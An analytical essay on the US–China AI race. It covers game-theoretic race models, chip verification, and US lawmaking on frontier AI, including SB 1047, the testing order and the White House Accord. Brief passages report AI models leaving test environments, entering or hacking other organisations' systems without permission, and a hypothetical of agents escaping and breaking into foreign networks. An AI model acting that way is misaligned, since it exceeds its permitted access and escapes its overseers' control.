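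Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Some sample values produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
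| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The comparisons between the percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how much a real precaution slows a team down. In every row, the outcome is safest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, which surprised the model's inventors. A team that knows a strong rival is just behind it has a reason to take risks.

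*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) gives a more mixed account of how information about rivals affects safety. A country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In its model, publishing every country's capabilities is usually safer than letting each country know only its own, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

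When capabilities are public, the leader in the 2013 model chooses

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 means 40%. This supports Anthropic's view that a longer lead makes caution affordable. But halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, so a policy that lengthens the lead by antagonising the rival may achieve nothing. If export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

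### When a longer lead is more dangerous

The 2013 model has only one round, so a country that is behind can't wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better, at the risk that the other will win in the meantime.

They found that a lead doesn't always increase safety. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe system because it has little to lose. In that case, the shared risk would fall if it caught up, since it could compete without gambling.

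A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why. Suppose a country will certainly lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster that ruins both countries. Count the disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e. The country does better by rushing if

e × (w + d) > d.

A country that is behind is more dangerous if it still has a decent chance of winning. Let e measure how much it minds the leader winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as disaster). If rushing would bring a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the country will rush when e is above 0.4. With the same risk of disaster but only a 2% chance of winning, it will rush only when e is above 0.91.

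Anthropic hopes to extend the American lead from several months to between one and two years. In this model, that might leave China so far behind that it stops competing, or just far enough behind to gamble. We can't tell which from the model, because nobody has measured w, d or e for either country.

A losing country also has options besides rushing its own AI. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what Beijing might do if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window" and move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

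Stafford and colleagues also warn safety researchers that making a risky technology somewhat safer can persuade a state to use it when it would otherwise have waited, which may cancel the benefit. This happens only while states are still avoiding the riskiest versions. Once they are using those versions, any improvement in safety helps.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. If the leader slows to a fraction p of the follower's speed, the follower gains 1 − p months every month, so the lead lasts

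L/(1 − p) months.

| Leader's speed | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A modest slowdown can therefore last for years before China catches up, even if China doesn't slow down in return. People who say that any slowdown gives China the lead are usually imagining the case in the bottom row.

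The table understates what the leader gives up by slowing down, though. At three-quarters speed, a leader with a six-month lead does 18 months of development in 24 months, which gives it six extra months for safety work. A full stop would give it the same six months, because the extra time equals the lead at any reduced speed. But going at three-quarters speed lets researchers spread that time over two years and several generations of models, which is better if they can learn something new from each generation.

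Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A six-month lead doesn't allow that much time, so getting it would require a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

Copying helps the leader here. If a fraction c of the follower's progress comes from imitating the leader's newest models, the lead lasts

L/((1 − p)(1 − c)) months.

If copying the leader accounts for a third of the follower's normal progress (c = 1/3), a six-month lead lasts 36 months when the leader slows to three-quarters speed and nine months when it stops completely. Copying also makes racing less useful, because when the leader speeds up, the follower does too.

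All these calculations assume that each country advances at a steady speed. If AI is accelerating research in both countries, each month of the lead covers more progress than the last, and a leader that slowed down at the wrong time could lose its advantage much sooner.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long online essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the arrival of superintelligence will be extremely volatile and that only "a healthy lead" will give democracies a margin for error. It also argues that only American leadership could realistically produce an international system to stop the technology from spreading.

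Supporters of racing doubt that China would slow down if the United States did. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "the Chinese won't pause", in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Even if China promised to slow down, it could train a model in secret. If the United States kept its own promise, it might then lose its lead and face a system built with fewer precautions.

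Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose an American system carries a 10% risk of disaster if its developers race and 5% if they take their time, while a Chinese system carries 20%. Suppose also that a safe Chinese victory would be 30% as bad for Americans as a disaster. The expected loss if China gets there first is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

If racing leaves China a 10% chance of being first, the expected loss from racing is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.44, or about 0.13. Slowing down is better as long as it leaves China's chance below about 22%. Above that, racing is better, even though it doubles the risk from the American system.

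The argument for racing is sound if slowing down would make a Chinese victory much more likely. A long unilateral pause probably would, but a slowdown that uses only part of the lead may not.

Another difficulty is that the United States has several competing teams. In the 2013 model, a leader can be careful when its nearest rival is some way behind. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another's nearest rivals, and they are often only weeks apart. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI executives cite China as the reason they can't stop, though the strongest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from their competitors at home.

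If the United States is six months ahead of China, an American AI company still can't slow down for six months without another American company taking its place. The companies could use the country's lead for safety only by slowing down together, which would take an agreement or a law. Anyone who values the lead because it allows time for caution therefore has a reason to want some regulation.

### The missile gap

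Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. In *The Missile Gap*, Gresham (2015) describes how intelligence estimates usually exceeded the observations behind them, and how analysts used those estimates to build worst-case scenarios. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 increased the alarm. When President Eisenhower tried to hold down military spending, generals went around him to Congress. Some of the money went on a nuclear-powered aircraft that Eisenhower's defence secretary called "a national disgrace". John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a promise to close the gap.

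American Heritage notes that the missile gap favored the United States and that Eisenhower knew it. In September 1961, with Kennedy in office, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at only 10 to 25. Soviet leaders had known all along that they were behind and had let the Americans keep guessing.

Sheldon Ungar, who later separated moral panics from alarms about risk, applied the idea of moral panic to the arms race in a 1990 article and then in a book, *The Rise and Fall of Nuclearism* (1992). He argues that Soviet challenges to American nuclear supremacy set off real surges of fear, which politicians used to get funding for huge arsenals. But he found that leaders usually failed when they tried to create a panic on purpose. Gresham thinks the missile gap looks more like a panic that elites engineered, though he finds it implausible that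 they declared an emergency for no reason. His statistical analysis suggests that elites had only limited power, since presidential speeches seemed to influence the public but had little effect on newspapers.

A fear of China could likewise be sincere, useful to the people who spread it, and greatly exaggerated. Marc Andreessen's essay calls the fear of AI a moral panic. But in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the essay also names Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI. Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis from people who fear extinction but didn't propose one for his own fear of China.

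The comparison with the missile gap has limits, because Kennedy was wrong about which country was ahead, while Bessent and Amodei say that the United States leads but China might overtake it. The public models do show a gap of only months, and predictions like this sometimes come true. *A perilous sense of security*, an essay on the nuclear arms race, says that the Soviet land-based missile force was larger than the American one from 1969 on, but that both arsenals were by then so big that the difference didn't matter.

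The atomic bomb is a closer parallel for safety. American scientists started work on it because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one, but the project continued, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Evidence that a rival isn't really competing may not be enough to stop a race once it has begun.

### Whether China is in the same race

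In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Washington has misread China's strategy. He thinks China is focused on long-term development, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. He regards the story of a race for a decisive strategic advantage as fiction, and as dangerous because governments that believe it may start such a race.

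The belief has already affected policy. The Wire China says that the Biden administration reportedly imposed its broad controls on chip exports partly to secure an AGI lead over China. The Trump administration has seemed more sceptical of AGI but still talks about a race that only one country can win. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are on different paths to AI leadership, so there is no single finish line.

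A good deal of evidence supports this reading of the Chinese government. Beijing strongly emphasizes using AI in factories and public services, and it discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips when they were available. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything would be very unlikely to turn down better chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have both named AGI as their goal, and Moonshot's models are close behind the best American ones. A company can produce dangerous AI even if its government hasn't planned a race. Chinese developers therefore might not stay behind if American ones slowed down, even though Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing has not organised a sprint to superintelligence.

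His argument bears most on enmity. If each government learned that the other mainly wanted growth, it would have less to fear from losing, and in both models that would give it less reason to cut corners on safety.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American advocates of a pause seldom ask their country to stop alone. The blog post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent protest, whose plan at no step requires the United States to pause by itself. He wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

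The second step requires China's leaders to believe in the danger, and it would be hard to convince them with evidence about systems that don't exist. Even sympathetic listeners in the United States struggle with the question of what a superintelligence would do. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, compares people who ask it to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. Evidence about today's agents should be more persuasive, because Chinese researchers can repeat the experiments on their own models.

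In *Ahead of Beijing*, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount a trip to China about two weeks before Trump met Xi Jinping there in May 2026. They went as private researchers to talk about loss of control over AI, which they considered a danger to both countries.

Official talks have produced less. Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls that agreement modest. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote before the May summit that earlier dialogues on AI had failed but that this one could be different. By early September the two governments had planned a dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side, but the Center for American Progress noted a conflicting report that AI would not be discussed.

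Contact between the American and Chinese governments is useful even if they agree on nothing else. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick, credible explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation.

The Lima accord concerns only nuclear weapons, so it does nothing to slow AI development. Neither government can easily check whether the other is complying. Still, the accord is evidence against the assumption that Beijing will never accept a limit on AI.

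An agreement to slow down would have to offer China something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, because a laggard that cheats loses the shared technology. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

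Amodei's plan keeps the export controls, so it withholds what China most wants. The US government could instead offer China medical or scientific AI, but it would have to be sure that this did not also help China build frontier models.

### What verification would need

During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the first agreement to limit strategic arms, in 1972, relied on this. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

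Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are processing. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced the snapshots. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory, so that no country could secretly stockpile them.

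A country could conceivably hide a large training run. At typical efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months. That many chips are hard to hide, but smugglers have moved chips on a similar scale. American prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China illegally, and those servers could have held more than 30,000 chips. Hiding a run also gets easier each year, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster train an equally capable model.

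Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating quickly enough. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries agree to advance at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. China then gains half a month of progress on the United States every month. If inspectors discover this after six months, China has gained three months, and the United States is still three months ahead. The lead gives inspectors time to catch cheating, which is a better reason to protect it than the hope of winning a race.

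China has no such protection. If the United States cheated for six months, China would fall another three months behind, so it has more reason than the United States to insist on strict inspection. American companies would then have to let Chinese inspectors, or neutral ones Beijing trusted, into the data centres where they train their most valuable models.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to verify, because it restricts how a company uses a model it already has. Inspectors could not tell from counting chips whether a model was designing its successor or writing ordinary software. They would need access to the company's internal records and perhaps a desk in its offices. Amodei has proposed that kind of access for independent evaluators, but a foreign government's inspectors could learn enough from it to copy the company's research.

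## How the two arguments have been used in lawmaking, and who gains from them

A treaty with China is still a proposal, but American politicians have already made several decisions about domestic AI rules. Opponents of the rules used the competitiveness argument in nearly every case. It is harder to tell whether the argument persuaded anyone, because politicians don't always give their real reasons.

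### California's two attempts

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they controlled, and a new state board would have overseen their work.

Opponents of SB 1047 used both arguments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such rules rested on an illusion of existential risk. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill would undermine America's global leadership in AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported federal regulation that would preserve the American lead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI named China as a rival in the letter and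 said the bill could drive talent out of California.

Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms his bill addressed, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that this was "not science fiction at all". He replied to OpenAI that it hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill in its letter. His complaint was fair, because an objection to state rules in general would apply equally to a law that cost almost nothing.

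Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after lobbying that *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) calls intense. His published reasons did not include China or panic. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Earlier that month, he had told a conference that signing the wrong bills could damage California's competitiveness.

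Supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom had exaggerated its burden. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, says the bill mostly required a developer to have, publish and follow a safety policy. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

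Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law and much less demanding than the bill he vetoed. Like that bill, it uses computing power to determine which developers it covers, so either Newsom had changed his mind about that criterion or it had not been his decisive objection. A group of experts he had appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

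### Washington against the states

Congress had nearly blocked both laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would handicap American companies against China.

Few of the ban's opponents talked about extinction. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could imitate. Many state officials of both parties objected to losing their powers. Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a shorter ban, but she withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. Many senators objected to stopping the states before Congress had passed anything to replace their laws, so the vote doesn't show that they had rejected the competitiveness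 argument.

Trump tried again to curb state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order described a "race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and directed the attorney general to challenge such laws in court. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026. Federal pressure may have contributed, but legislators had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

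An executive order can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override some of them. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the administration presented its proposals as a way to win the AI race but gave few details.

Rivalry with other countries can also be a reason to regulate. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft "Great American AI Act". The law firm Haug Partners describes it as a federal framework that would make the United States the global standard-setter for vetting AI.

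### The testing order that Trump cancelled

After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, federal officials spent weeks drafting an executive order that would have let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan and that executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony on 21 May when Trump called it off.

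Trump said he didn't want to endanger the lead over China. This is the best evidence in the legislative record that the competitiveness argument affected a decision, because the person who made the decision gave it as his reason. But David Sacks had also called him that day. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared the review would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

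Semafor also names Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who persuaded the White House to stop. PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump himself was "not keen" on the draft. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these things mattered.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter order. That week his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured government safety testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, organised the 2023 pause letter and so had an interest in the result.

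On 2 June, Trump signed a shorter version. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows a developer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. An Axios source credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and pressing for the ban on licensing, along with an official at the National Economic Council.

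MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks praised the change from 90 days to 30 because American labs could now comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, a 30-day test would not reduce the country's lead, even if it were compulsory. He would then have to oppose a compulsory test for his other reason, that it could turn into a licence. Lawyers at Skadden were less sure that there would be no delay. Their *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advised customers to prepare for a possible wait.

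The lobbying firm BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to make testing mandatory, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

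The review was also less voluntary than the text suggests. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that refused could find it harder to win government contracts. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the framework as "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could threaten to impose export controls immediately. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models, and the company withdrew them from all its customers. The administration had rejected a voluntary 90-day test for fear of losing the lead, but it interrupted the sale of leading American models with hardly any warning.

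### The terms of the Accord

On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his government already had tremendous power over AI companies, according to Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*. Fifteen days later, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control it calls for:

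1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
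4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim at Doonbeg that people were warning of "things that won't happen". By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. But the Accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so Trump could sign it without giving up the competitiveness argument.

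According to Basu, Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The text is compatible with both views, since it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The Accord gave no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

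| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

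The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep every December promise before an auditor has examined any model. The last commitment is weaker than the others because, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting.

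### Who gains from rules

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. Such capture should produce rules that keep out small competitors, as in Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers, and SB 53 fits that pattern badly. Licensing or limits on open-weight models would fit it much better, because Anthropic's leading models are closed.

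Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In his account, Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors adopt testing practices it already has.

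Whether slowing AI development helps the leading company depends on the rule. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, followers have less chance to overtake. But if a limit applies only to the most capable models, it restricts the leader first and lets the others catch up.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The company did limit the release of Mythos, which presumably cost it sales. Karpf also accused him of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That criticism has been weaker since November, when Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block a model's release.

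The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. If rivals all stop improving their products, customers may pay the same price for less, and the companies save money on training.

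Similar public statements are not enough to prove an agreement, but if there was one, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court told it to take that argument to Congress.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that merely obey a statute are not conspiring.

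Critics also object to the source of the advocates' money. Much of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

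Advocates can answer that charity has to pay for this work because there is little profit in preventing extinction. Some of the groups also want a pause, which would destroy much of the value of any investment in Anthropic. But if ten organisations share a donor, their agreement can't be counted as ten independent opinions, because the donor may have chosen them for their views.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, co-founded a company that sold AI safety services. Critics said in 2024 that the company would profit from SB 1047, so he gave up his shares and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with theirs.

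### Who gains from fewer rules

Opponents of regulation have at least as much money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. In November 2025, the *New York Times* counted 449 investments Sacks held in companies with ties to AI while he was shaping federal AI policy. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money.

Some of the industry's money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI, and said it wanted a single national framework rather than no rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress.

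Early advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that did business with immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The advertisements used neither of the two arguments. Political spending can defeat a supporter of regulation without persuading voters that regulation is a mistake.

Some industry money also supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A single company's position can also be mixed. OpenAI supported the May testing order, and Semafor reports that it was pressing for state regulation with the White House's approval. At the same time, its president was helping to fund a committee that fought the sponsor of a state law.

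Jensen Huang's interests conflict with the usual form of the competitiveness argument, because Nvidia gains from selling chips to China. In November 2025, he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about new rules in American states. He had also been lobbying for permission to sell there. The next month, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and Sacks defended such sales. Scott Alexander estimates that selling advanced chips could reduce the United States' computing advantage far more than safety rules would.

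Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on American technology, and that Huawei will have fewer customers and less money for research. This is a coherent strategy for keeping the lead in chips, though it may shorten the lead in models. But anyone who defends chip sales this way can't consistently oppose a month of testing on the grounds that any loss of the lead in models would be intolerable.

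### What a motive can show

A person's motive doesn't make an argument better or worse. Anyone can read SB 53 and see whether it makes developers wait for permission, so Amodei's stake in the answer doesn't matter. Karpf's argument about embedded evaluators would be just as good if a rival company had paid him to write it.

Motive does matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose that a listener puts the chance of some danger inside an AI company at 10%, and that an insider then warns of it. How far the warning should change the listener's mind depends on how likely the insider would be to give it if there were no danger. With invented numbers:

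| Insider | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Even in the last row, the estimate is at least 10%. If Amodei's warnings were pure marketing, they would be worthless as evidence, but not a reason to think AI is safer. Likewise, Huang's reassurances aren't evidence of danger just because he sells chips.

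People are more believable when they lose something by speaking out, as Jacob Coxon did, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning was not necessarily against Anthropic's interests.

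The public must rely on testimony for much of what matters most, including what unreleased models can do, how often agents misbehave inside a company, and what the government's classified tests have found. On the day of the Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders could not have known about the dismissal at the time.

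Auditors can reduce this dependence if they are independent. Karpf doubts that evaluators inside an AI company would be independent. He argues that if the company's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would have a stake in its success. If they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

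An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his concern. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as each AI company will hire its own auditor under the Accord. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports that auditors became 80% less likely to say falsely that a plant met the legal limit when they were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The plants also polluted less.
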